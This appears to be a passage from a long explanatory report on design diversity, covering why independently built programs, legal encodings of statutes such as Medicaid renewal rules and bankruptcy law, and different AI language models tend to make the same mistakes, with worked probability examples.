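For such an office, two programs may be enough. Suppose 18 of the 48 agent-written programs contain the circle mistake, and the office picks two of the 48 at random. There is a 48% chance that exactly one has the mistake, in which case the two would disagree on the first affected input and reveal it. There is a 14% chance that both have it, and then they would agree on the wrong answer. In the remaining 38% of cases, neither has it.

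Writing programs independently helps only with mistakes that the programmers make themselves. Bishop describes an experiment with reactor software in which 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing left 18 faults, 10 of them from the specification, so it had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but only two of the specification faults.

Anna's problem is of that kind. Three teams working from a specification that uses "date of the bank transfer" would all write programs that award her nothing for May. The teams could disagree about her wages only if they started from the statute.

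## Why do independent designers make the same mistakes?

Teams that start from the statute may get the same cases wrong even if they never speak to each other. Most claims for Anna's supplement are easy. If someone is paid the same wage on the 15th of every month, every sensible reading of "income in the month" gives the same award. A claim with two paydays in one month is hard because the award depends on the reading. So if one team's program gets a claim wrong, the claim is probably hard, and another team's program may well get it wrong too.

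### Hard cases and easy cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a mathematical model at NASA. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for the same task, and let d(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. This share is the difficulty of the input. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on x with probability d(x)². For a randomly chosen input, the probability is the average of d(x)² over all inputs:

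P(both fail) = E[d²] = E[d]² + Var(d)

E stands for the average, and Var(d) is the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be E[d]² alone. The variance cannot be negative, so programs fail together more often than independence predicts unless all inputs are equally difficult.

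Suppose 1% of claims are hard because they have two paydays in the month. Suppose also that half of all teams would write a program that gets these claims wrong, while only one team in 1,000 would get any given easy claim wrong. In a million claims, an average program then fails on 5,990, of which 5,000 are hard. If programs failed independently, two of them would both fail on about 36 claims. Instead, they both fail on an average of 2,500 hard claims and about one easy claim, a total about 70 times as high. If one program fails on a claim, there is a 42% chance that the other does too, compared with 0.6% for a claim picked at random.

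The teams in this model already have no contact, so separating them more strictly cannot make their failures independent. Making the task easier cannot do so either, unless every claim becomes equally easy. If every claim had a difficulty of 30%, the programs would fail often, but their failures would be independent.

The figure of 2,500 is an average over many possible pairs of teams. If all the hard claims depend on the same reading, any given pair will fail together on all 10,000 or on none. Both teams have a 25% chance of choosing the wrong reading and a 25% chance of choosing the right one. The other 50% of the time they disagree, which at least alerts the ministry.

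Even mild differences in difficulty can remove most of the benefit expected from independence. Eckhardt and Lee gave an example in which no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail, and a single program failed on about one input in 5,000. Using the majority output of five programs reduced failures by a factor of about 100, but if the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 100,000. Eckhardt and Lee chose these difficulties for illustration because they had no data. Measuring the difficulty d(x) requires many programs written for the same task, so an agency that commissions two or three cannot do it.

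Voting can also make errors more likely. If 60% of teams would misread a provision, a majority of three programs will be wrong 65% of the time, and adding more programs pushes that figure toward 100%. Before 2019, polling more Norwegian lawyers about benefits and travel would probably have made NAV more confident in its mistake.

### Two different methods

Difficulty depends on who writes the programs as well as on the input. A claim with two paydays may confuse programmers who have always had a monthly salary, while a payroll clerk would spot the problem at once. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore extended the model to teams that use different methods. Let a(x) be the difficulty of an input for teams using method A, and b(x) its difficulty for teams using method B. Then:

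P(both fail) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If those inputs tend to be easy for the other method, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose method A has trouble with the 10,000 claims that have two paydays, and method B has trouble with a different 10,000, from people who moved house during the month. All the other numbers stay the same. The two programs now fail together on about 11 claims in a million, compared with 36 under independence and 2,501 when both teams used the same method. But if 100 claims were hard for both methods, the number would rise to 36, the same as under independence. To do better than independence, the methods would need almost entirely separate weaknesses, and someone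 would have to know this before choosing them.

Researchers have found negative covariance only in retrospect. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for two earlier experiments. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's missile programs and negative for an experiment in which researchers had planted the errors themselves. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative result contrived and saw no way to justify assuming one in a real application. The contest programs written by people and by AI are a more natural example, since some groups of them failed together less often than expected by chance, but nobody had designed them to complement each other.

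Bishop describes a follow-up to the reactor project with teams in England, Norway and Finland, in which researchers switched individual faults on and off to see which pairs caused failures on the same inputs. Some pairs never did, because one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0.

A benefits office might be able to use this by telling one team to resolve every doubt in the claimant's favour and another to resolve every doubt against. If the first program errs only by wrongly granting claims and the second only by wrongly refusing them, they cannot both be wrong about whether the same person qualifies. Their disagreements would give the office a list of doubtful claims, although staff might have to settle a great many of them by hand. The instructions would have no effect on doubts the teams did not notice.

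Even with a positive covariance, using different methods usually helps. Because (a − b)² is never negative, E[ab] cannot exceed the average of E[a²] and E[b²]. So a pair with one program from each method fails together no more often than the average of a pair that uses only A and a pair that uses only B. If one method produces much poorer programs, though, the mixed pair can still fail together more often than a pair that uses only the better method.

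### Which causes does a second team remove?

The models require only a number for how difficult each input is, not the reason it is difficult. The reason matters to an agency, however, because a second team protects against only some causes of difficulty.

| Cause of the error | Example | Effect of a second team |
|---|---|---|
| One programmer's slip | A plus sign typed as a minus | Usually exposes it |
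| A hard part of the problem | Three points inside a circle | Exposes it if only one team gets it wrong |
| A gap in the specification | No rule for a transfer sent in May that arrives in June | Exposes it if the teams fill the gap differently |
| A wrong instruction in the specification | Count wages by date of transfer | None, if both teams follow it |
| Shared training | Norwegian lawyers who started from Norwegian law | Little, unless the second team trained elsewhere |
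| Shared tools | A fault in the compiler, which turns code into instructions for the machine | None, unless the teams use different tools |

Hard parts of a problem can make independently written programs fail on the same inputs, even when their mistakes are different. In the NASA study of aircraft navigation software, one module had to detect broken sensors so that the rest of the program could ignore them. Bishop reports that two dissimilar faults in this module often caused failures on the same inputs. He suggests that both mattered mainly when a sensor had just changed from working to broken. In a benefits program, the equivalent might be the month when someone starts a job or has a child.

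Gaps in the specification are easier to deal with, because programmers ask about them. The NASA teams asked an average of 150 questions each, compared with 11 in a later project with a better specification. Project coordinators send corrections to every team, which closes the gaps. But if a coordinator misunderstands the law, every team gets the same wrong answer, when they might otherwise have guessed differently.

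It is hard to tell whether designers make the same mistake because they share training or because the problem is difficult. The students who overlooked the 180-degree angle may have done so because the case is awkward or because of how schools teach geometry. Testing a second team from the same schools would not show which.

Shared tools matter more in some industries than in others. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a report for the British nuclear industry, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) consider it essential for airliners to use different processors, because manufacturers have to buy complex chips that are notorious for design faults. An agency has less to fear from its processors than from a shared table of benefit rates or a date calculation that both teams copy from an older system.

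Testing can also affect how much the programs have in common. An agency would naturally compare its two programs' results before launch and correct whatever made them disagree. In a second round of the reactor project, this exposed 31 of 33 faults. It also revealed an error in the earlier programs, which had been judged perfect because an acceptance test was wrong. In another experiment, similar comparisons found only 123 of 270 faults. Bishop thinks this is partly because the reactor researchers investigated every disagreement, whereas the other experiment counted a fault as found only if the correct programs outvoted the faulty one.

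Comparing the programs during testing removes the mistakes on which they differ but leaves those they share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes a trade-off in which each program becomes more reliable but the programs may become less diverse. Testing is still worthwhile, but a long run of agreement after testing is weaker evidence that both programs are right than the same run would have been before it.

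### Forcing teams to differ

Managers can require teams to use different languages, algorithms or specifications instead of leaving differences to chance. Engineers call this forced diversity. Littlewood and Strigini found no statistical evidence on which of these requirements work best, and an experiment would be expensive and might reveal little about the next project. They offer their advice as informed opinion. They recommend keeping the teams separate, adding any cheap differences that do no obvious harm, and concentrating on the early stages, when teams decide what the program should do.

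Programming languages have received the most study. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) used the largest collection of programs, 2.5 million submissions to a contest website with more than 1,500 problems. The contestants came from all over the world and were about 22 years old on average. For most problems, van der Meulen ran the submissions on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs and compared the results with those of a correct program.

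A pair of reliable programs produced undetected failures about 100 times less often than a single reliable program did. Failures of unreliable programs were close to independent. The model suggests this is because poor programs fail on all sorts of inputs, but as programs improve, their remaining failures tend to be on the hard inputs. Two good programs therefore give better protection than two bad ones, but their failures are further from independent.

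Mixing C, C++ and Pascal brought a modest further gain. This was a mild test, since C++ grew out of C. In the experiment with coding agents, Ron and colleagues used Python, Rust and Pascal, which differ more. For each language, they found exactly 419 inputs on which two or more programs failed, probably because programs in all three languages contained the circle mistake. A different language can prevent errors that come from the language itself, such as a number too large for the space that C reserves for it, but not errors in the programmer's geometry.

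Van der Meulen also tested run-time checks, in which a program examines its own results, for instance for plausibility. These helped much less, and much less consistently, than a second program, because it was largely luck whether a check matched the programmers' mistakes. However, they did almost no harm. In a benefits program, a check for months in which a claimant's wage suddenly doubles would catch Anna's case, but only if someone had thought to add it.

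Nogueira and colleagues compared the text and structure of AI-written programs and found that those from different models were clearly less alike than those from the same model. But most of the differences were superficial, and the programs still failed on many of the same inputs. An agency therefore can't judge how well it is protected against shared errors by looking at how little code two programs have in common.

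Giving the teams different specifications seems more promising, because it could affect mistakes that both would otherwise inherit. A few early experiments tried this, but Bishop considers the benefit uncertain. The specifications might also describe different tasks. He found better evidence for writing one specification in a more formal notation, which reduced gaps and ambiguities.

### Airbus and Boeing

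Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about whether forced diversity is worthwhile. The flight controls of the Airbus A320 use pairs of computers, and the two computers in each pair run different software. If their outputs differ by more than a set margin, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of programs, takes over. Airbus treated this diversity as an extra precaution and did not rely on it to have the aircraft certified as safe.

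Boeing used different processors in its 777 but decided against having separate teams write different versions of the software. Those teams would have had to limit their contact with the engineers who designed the aircraft's systems, and Boeing regarded that contact as an important protection against wrong requirements. A benefits agency faces the same choice. Programmers who regularly talk to its lawyers may avoid more misreadings than two teams that work apart from them, but they will also adopt any the lawyers make.

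Experience doesn't settle the question. When Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the field in 2001, there were no reports of a catastrophe caused by design faults in software with this kind of protection. Programs had disagreed in service, but this did not prove that the second program had caught a design fault, because a passing hardware fault or a small difference between two correct programs could also cause a disagreement. Nobody could tell whether spending the same money on one program would have worked as well.

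### Using different information

A second system can also use different information from the first. An aircraft may have instruments that measure altitude by different physical principles, and a reactor may have two shutdown systems, one triggered by temperature and the other by pressure. Engineers call this functional diversity. Where possible, Bishop prefers it to writing several programs from the same requirements, because it offers some protection if those requirements are wrong.

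Littlewood and colleagues warn that functional diversity, such as the use of different sensors, does not guarantee independent failures. Different sensors make physical faults less likely to occur together, but the teams that write the software may still find the same situations difficult. Littlewood and colleagues treat functional diversity as a special case of forced diversity, so anyone who claims that failures will seldom coincide needs evidence.

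A cheaper, related approach, which engineers call data diversity, is to run the same program again on slightly altered data. When Ammann and Knight tried it on the missile programs, the chance that a program would fail again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. If the ministry reran Anna's case with her second payday moved from 30 May to 1 June, her award for May would jump from nothing to 300 euros. That wouldn't prove an error, but it would show staff that the whole award depended on a two-day difference in her payday.

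The ministry could achieve full functional diversity by having a second program calculate Anna's earnings from her employer's work rota instead of her bank transfers. The second program would award her 300 euros for May, so the two programs would give different results the first time she had two paydays in a month. The ministry would also have the rota if a court later told it to count wages in the month people earned them. But it would have to collect rotas from every employer, and the programs would give different results for many people simply because they are paid a month in arrears.

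Much depends on what an agency does when two sources of information disagree. Robodebt also compared two sources, but the department let averaged tax figures override what people had reported unless they could prove the average wrong.

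## Do separate teams encode the same law differently?

Most experiments with separately written programs use geometry, navigation or puzzle problems with known answers. The closest equivalent for a real law is the American Medicaid programme. Each state runs its own eligibility system, but all must follow the same federal rule for renewing cover. In 2023, 29 states and Washington, D.C. admitted that their systems broke this rule, all by judging whole households instead of individuals.

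### Maria and John

People on Medicaid have to renew their coverage periodically. The state must first try to renew it automatically by checking wage, tax and benefit records. If the records aren't enough, the state sends a form, and people who don't return it lose their coverage. States must decide separately for each person whether the records are enough.

*Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, gives the example of Maria, aged 35, and her son John, aged 4. In their state, adults qualify with a household income of up to 133% of the federal poverty line, and children with up to 210%. According to the records, Maria and John's household income is 200% of the line.

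| | Each person separately | Whole household |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | John passes, Maria doesn't | The household fails |
| Whose cover depends on the form | Maria's | Maria's and John's |
| Maria returns it and confirms her income | John keeps his cover | John probably keeps his cover |
| Nobody returns it | John keeps his cover | John loses his cover |

Maria loses her own cover in every case. She may see no point in returning the form, without realising that John's cover depends on it.

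Children were affected most because their income limits are higher. Most states set the limit for adults at or below 133% of the federal poverty level, while the median limit for children is 255%. In Wyoming, parents qualify up to 48% and children up to 200%, according to Axios' *Biden admin warns states about kids losing Medicaid coverage*. But adults could lose cover too. In another of CMS's examples, a couple and their daughter all meet the income limit, but the records don't settle some other question about the husband. A household system would make his wife's and daughter's cover depend on his paperwork.

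States estimated that they had wrongly removed roughly 500,000 people (Corallo and Tolbert, 2023, *Understanding Medicaid Ex Parte Renewals During the Unwinding*). Nevada and Pennsylvania each identified more than 100,000 people affected, so two of the 30 systems probably accounted for at least two fifths of the total.

John might have done no better without the software, because an office that sent every family a form would also have removed him when nobody returned it. But by October 2023, states had used automatic checks for 55% of the people whose cover they had renewed, and those people didn't have to return a form. The fault kept John from being renewed this way.

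### How the fault came to light

The US Digital Service, a federal team of technology specialists, first noticed the fault while helping several states with their systems, according to its *Individual/household determinations*. State officials usually see only their own system. Many states "were not aware" that renewing by household could be a problem, the head of the association of state Medicaid directors told Axios. Some had even worked with CMS to certify their systems without any specific mention of this requirement, she added, so the federal check missed the fault too.

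Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Breaking News* suggests that the fault may have been removing people for a decade. It became more visible in 2023 because states had kept almost everyone enrolled during the pandemic and were now reviewing them all. States could have seen a warning sign in their own statistics. Children should pass the automatic check more often than adults because their income limits are higher, so similar pass rates for both suggest a fault.

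On 30 August 2023, CMS gave states two weeks to test their systems and report back, so the total of 30 counts the systems whose operators admitted the fault. Florida and Texas reported that they judged people individually, but Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* reports that Texas hardly renewed anyone automatically. Texas had already removed between 500,000 and 750,000 children, some of whom may no longer have qualified. A state could pass this test and still remove eligible children through paperwork. Georgia admitted the fault but was still working out how many people it affected.

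The states at least had something better to test against than their own reading of the rule. CMS had attached Maria and John's case to its letter, with the correct result for each possible reply.

### Shared code or a shared misreading?

If one company had sold the same faulty program to all 30, this would be a single error copied 30 times, and little evidence about separate teams. Neither CMS's letter nor the USDS guide names the companies that built the systems, so we can't tell from them how many states shared code. A list of every state's vendors, including states without the fault, would help settle this. If most of the faulty systems came from a few vendors and most of the sound ones came from others, copying would be the more likely explanation.

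The fault took several forms, which suggests that it wasn't just one line of code copied between systems. USDS describes some systems that recorded the automatic check's results only for the whole case, and others in which a warning about one person blocked the entire family. Some applied the adults' income limit to children. Others used a crude filter that discarded whole families before the program applied the eligibility rules. These different mistakes could all make John lose his cover, much as unrelated faults in the NASA navigation programs caused failures on the same inputs.

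If the designers organised their databases by family, they may have given each family a single answer because that was easiest to produce, rather than because they misread the rule. Perhaps nobody checked whether the law allowed it. The state directors' remark about certification fits this explanation better than it fits a deliberate reading of the regulation.

### Restoring the cover

CMS told the affected states to stop removing people through the faulty process and to restore cover from the day it ended. States also had to explain to people how to get unpaid medical bills covered. If a state couldn't quickly identify the individuals affected, it had to reinstate the whole household, so Maria might get her cover back along with John.

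This was easier than recalculating millions of Australian debts, because the states did not have to work out an amount for each person. It also put the cost of imperfect records on the government. But restoring cover can only pay for treatment that people received, so it does not make up for an appointment that parents cancelled because they thought their child was uninsured.

To protect people while programmers repaired the code, USDS suggested that the state copy its current data into a separate test system, run the next month's renewals there and look for people whom the program wrongly removed. Staff would then renew those people in the real system before the real run. This works because the program reliably makes the same errors in the test as it would in the real run.

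By October 2023, Nevada and Virginia had announced that they had reinstated people. CMS later gave all states until 31 December 2026, more than three years after its letter, to comply with every federal renewal rule. States had to submit their plans by the end of 2024, according to Manatt's *CMS Guidance on Expectations for State Compliance*.

### Three people, one Copyright Act

Researchers can use an experiment to ensure that nobody shares code. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia separately turned parts of the Copyright Act into machine-readable rules. In the first week, they encoded four exceptions to copyright, such as the one for research or study, without talking to each other. They then spent two hours agreeing on how to express the main legal terms, and in the second week they encoded three other sections independently.

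The researchers measured how much text the three versions shared, before and after standardizing names and formatting.

| Average similarity between two people's versions | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

These figures exaggerate the disagreement. One person may write "if A or B, then C" where another writes "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The two versions always give the same result, but the comparison counts them as different. The sections also differed between the weeks, so the second set may have been easier to encode the same way.

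Some of the differences changed what the encoded law required. The Act lists five matters that people "shall" consider when deciding whether copying for research is fair. One of the three assistants did not encode this as an obligation, so a program based on that version might allow a decision that ignored all five.

The meeting made the versions more alike but not necessarily more accurate, since the similarity would have risen just as much if the assistants had agreed on a wrong definition. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), two groups of four people used a fixed four-step method to encode eight sections of the same Act. The paper reports a significant improvement over the earlier experiment. A common method should help a large team combine its work, but an agency that wants a second opinion also needs to know where people would have differed without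 that method.

### When the facts cause the disagreement

Another experiment tested the legal results that encoded rules produced. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) had 14 people, some of them lawyers, each encode seven passages of Italian criminal and private law, along with short stories to which the rules applied. A program then worked out the legal results. The average error rate was only 6%.

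However, the conditions were favourable. The researchers had chosen the 14 participants from about 30 candidates after trial exercises, and they could correct their work after consulting each other. The same group encoded both the laws and the stories, and Cristani and colleagues expect the error rate to rise if different people do the two jobs.

In one story, a woman agreed to buy a set of knives only after testing them, and all the participants called the agreement a sale. In another, a man poisoned his brother with arsenic after years of abuse. The rules prescribed life imprisonment for killing with poison or premeditation. But one participant argued that the abuse amounted to provocation, which can reduce a sentence, and the participants reached contradictory conclusions.

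That disagreement was partly about which facts belonged in the case. Comparing two programs would reveal neither this disagreement nor the choices Dutch officials make when they enter a case, unless the comparison also covered how staff entered the facts.

### Fifteen bankruptcy tools

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, found far more errors, even though their passage of law was short. They recruited 19 computer scientists (mostly students) and six law students. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours, including a warm-up exercise, to build an online tool that would advise people about American bankruptcy law.

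Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the passage lists three kinds that it does not: debts from fraud and similar wrongs, child support and other family payments, and certain educational debts. The educational debts can still be cancelled if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Each debt is assessed separately, so someone with both child support and a student loan must keep paying the child support but may be able to have the loan cancelled.

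Thirteen of the 15 tools gave wrong or incomplete advice about people with more than one kind of debt. Some stopped asking questions once the user mentioned child support, so they never asked about student loans. Several teams thought people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One pair said this didn't seem right but accepted it because the text appeared to say so.

Working with a law student made little difference. Five of the six mixed teams got the structure wrong, as did eight of the nine teams of computer scientists, and neither type of team made errors that the other avoided. Several law students understood the passage but didn't convey its meaning in the outlines and flowcharts they wrote for their partners. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt. When another law student noticed a fault in the finished tool, the programmer replied that it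 must come from the outline, and the pair left the tool unchanged.

The two successful teams had discussed the law in more depth. On one team, two computer scientists disagreed about the passage, and one of them looked it up and convinced the other. On the other team, the law student learned how the code worked and wrote instructions in a similar form. Disagreement within a team can apparently partly substitute for a second team, if someone follows it up.

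The teams differed more over "undue hardship", which American courts interpret in two main ways. Six of the nine computer science teams asked users whether it applied to them. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left out the exception altogether, so its tool treated all student debt as impossible to discharge in bankruptcy.

Five of the six mixed teams, by contrast, made the courts' tests stricter. Some replaced the "minimal" standard of living in one test with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled loans for people above it. The law students chose clear limits because they thought a computer could not handle vague ones. These teams had no contact with each other, yet all five erred against the debtor for the same reason. An agency comparing their tools might have mistaken the strict reading for settled law.

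The participants had only a few hours and little experience, so the results apply more to volunteer projects than to a well-funded ministry, as Escher and colleagues also acknowledge. Despite their inexperience, 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, whereas none of the law students were.

### Checking a benefits calculator against a second one

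An outsider can also write the second version. Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website tells people whether they are likely to receive five kinds of benefit. It doesn't make official decisions, but people who get a discouraging answer may never apply. The state refused a request for its code, so Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, tested the site from outside.

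They generated 68,983 realistic households, mainly from census data, and used other surveys to estimate missing details. A script then entered each household on the website and recorded the answers. Meanwhile, a researcher with degrees in law and computer science wrote a separate program for the same benefits after working through hundreds of pages of statutes and manuals. They then looked for patterns in the households for which the website and the program gave different answers.

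| Households found eligible | Website | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 |
| Food assistance | 21,071 | 21,568 |

The website rejected every household for child care, including those that clearly qualified. For school meals, it often accepted households that didn't qualify, including a family of five with an income of $828,500, when the limit was $55,815.

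The error in food assistance was smaller but easier to explain. In one family of four, the parents earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The limit was $41,200, and the rules exclude a schoolchild's wages, so the family qualified. The website rejected them but accepted them when a researcher changed the son's income to zero, which showed that it was counting his wages.

This method gives an outsider a list of reproducible examples instead of one family's complaint. But when the two programs disagree, either could be wrong, and here the reference answers came from one researcher. The sources can also be wrong. Pennsylvania's manual still described a cash benefit that the state had abolished on 1 August 2019. The researcher caught this, but a second team that trusted the manual would have encoded the abolished benefit.

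The second program also shared some of the website's assumptions. For food assistance, people under one roof form separate households if they buy and prepare their meals separately. The website had no question about this and treated everyone as one household, and Escher and Banovic built the same assumption into their program. They discussed the problem, but comparing the two programs' results could not show whom it harmed. The assumption resembles the Medicaid fault, in which one relative's income could make another lose their cover.

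The test households can also hide differences between programs. If a website asks for monthly income and the survey gives only an annual figure, the method divides that figure by twelve. Anna would then appear to earn 975 euros every month and qualify for the full supplement all year. Even a perfect second program would agree with the ministry's, because no test claimant would have two paydays in one month.

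### Compare first, agree later

The Medicaid figures allow a rough estimate of how often a second system would help. Suppose someone had picked two of the 51 systems at random and entered Maria and John's details in both, with no reply to the form. If the states' reports are accurate, there is a 49% chance that one system would have kept John's cover and the other removed it, exposing the fault. The chance that both would have removed it is 34%, and the chance that both would have kept it is 17%.

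A majority vote of three randomly chosen systems would have done worse than a single system, removing John 63% of the time instead of 59%. When two encodings of a law disagree, the agency therefore needs someone to check the statute rather than a third program to break the tie.

When the teams start talking to each other also matters, because a misreading can start with the choice of terms. To test Anna's supplement, a ministry could give two teams the statute and cases of claimants with real pay calendars, then compare the results before anyone decides what "income in the month" means.

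## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A ministry could also leave "income in the month" undefined and have a language model decide each claim. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write replies. The ministry would give it the statute, Anna's bank records and any letters from her, and ask what she should receive for May. The model might identify her first wage in May as pay for work done mostly in April, and award her 300 euros even though nobody had coded an exception for two paydays.

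But training also leaves a model with tendencies in how it interprets vague words, and every office that uses the model gets the same tendencies. Nobody has written them down, so a lawyer can't find them in a specification, as they could find a criterion such as "date of the bank transfer".

In *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, Corbo (2026) recounts how the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", a pivotal term in an insurance case. He also tried "toboggan", which usually means a sled but in some regions means a knitted cap. ChatGPT mentioned only the sled. If every court asked the same model, people who use the word for a cap could be misunderstood everywhere. Corbo mentions comparing answers from several models as a guard against manipulation. This would also guard against omissions like the missing cap, but only if the models don't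 all make the same ones.

### Who uses them?

The clearest evidence that AI models are being used comes from courts. The body that administers Colombia's courts surveyed 3,152 judicial employees and found that about one in three had used AI systems, most often ChatGPT (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*). In a 2023 UNESCO survey, 40% of judges, lawyers and other court professionals had used such tools for work, mainly to look up law and draft documents. Neither figure shows how many decisions a model drafted.

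Reports about agencies are vaguer. Robles (2026) reports in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* that the US health department is testing AI on requests for government records. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, has an AI-driven system for prior authorization, the process of deciding whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for information about that system in March 2026. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, its staff members Cohen and Guariglia (2026) argue that the records show a need for stronger legal limits. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs say that AI won't replace the people who process claims. But Robles (2026) reports in *AI won’t replace human claims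 processors, VA officials say* that, according to Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, some employees say the department's claims technologies produce incorrect information.

"AI" can mean a language model, an older statistical method or hand-written rules, so these reports don't show that a language model decides anyone's claim, let alone how often it is wrong. For now, tests outside agencies have to substitute for that evidence.

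### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,042 questions about Colombian law, which legal experts had checked. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly and the weakest answered 57.7%. Administrative and procedural law were the hardest areas, and the models averaged 71% in each. The models had no internet access and had to answer from memory, so they might do better in an agency that gave them the relevant statute.

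Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would pick the same one a third of the time. If the average includes questions that only one model missed, 87% is somewhat too high. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. If models with these accuracies had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right on about 98%.

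Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, because the best single model beat the vote. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped an agency that didn't know which one to choose. The researchers also infer that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

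The models did much worse when they had to write their answers, which is closer to an official's work. None scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual agreement with the experts' answers. Only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong ones or did not exist. Multiple-choice tests can also hide questions that no model can answer correctly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found almost no such questions in a multiple-choice science test, but found some when the models had to answer the same questions in their own words.

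### Larger tests and newer models

Applying the results of the larger studies of shared errors to public decisions is an extrapolation, because those studies don't use benefit claims or court cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from two public leaderboards, whose multiple-choice questions cover academic and professional subjects. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions both models in a pair got wrong.

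| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42% | 60% |
| Added if both models have the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same basic architecture | 7.6 points | Not known |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

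Models of similar size also agreed more often. Buying from two companies therefore helps a little, but an agency that picks the two most accurate models may lose that benefit. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the companies had announced no connection.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions, and again found correlated errors. This task is more like an official's judgement, but the researchers measured errors against their own ratings, which other people might dispute.

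Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to pick the better of two answers to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs of answers, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

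effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation. Three models with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3/2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. The bracketed term is also the factor by which correlation increased the variance in an agency's number of errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on the simpler task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. By the same formula, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

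Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on such tasks. But Kohli formed each group at random from the 100 people's answers, so the estimate leaves out whatever real colleagues have in common. Ten NAV caseworkers with the same circular might have been worth little more than one independent vote on the question of travel within Europe.

### Similar models or hard questions?

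Eckhardt and Lee's point that hard inputs alone can make programs fail together also applies to AI models. Suppose an exam has 60 easy questions, which every model gets right, and 40 hard ones, which each model has a 50% chance of getting right regardless of how the others answer. Each model scores about 80%, so an analyst who knows only the scores would expect two models to both miss 4% of the questions. They actually both miss about 10%. The correlation between their errors is 0.375, close to what Kohli measured, even though the models have nothing in common except the exam.

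A tempting wrong option has a similar effect. If each model that gets a question wrong has a 75% chance of choosing one particular wrong option, and otherwise picks one of the other two wrong options at random, two wrong models will give the same answer 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the HELM figure.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection to earlier studies of AI models. They reanalyzed the same two leaderboards and estimated the difficulty of each question and answer option. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement shrank and some of it turned slightly negative. They also prove that a baseline with enough parameters can explain any pattern of agreement, so analysts have to decide beforehand which reasons for agreement to treat as normal.

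The result also depends on which models are in the sample. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost disappeared, because questions that all of them missed looked hard. The correlation returned as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. This problem would be worst in a study that used only copies of one model, since every shared error would look like a hard question.

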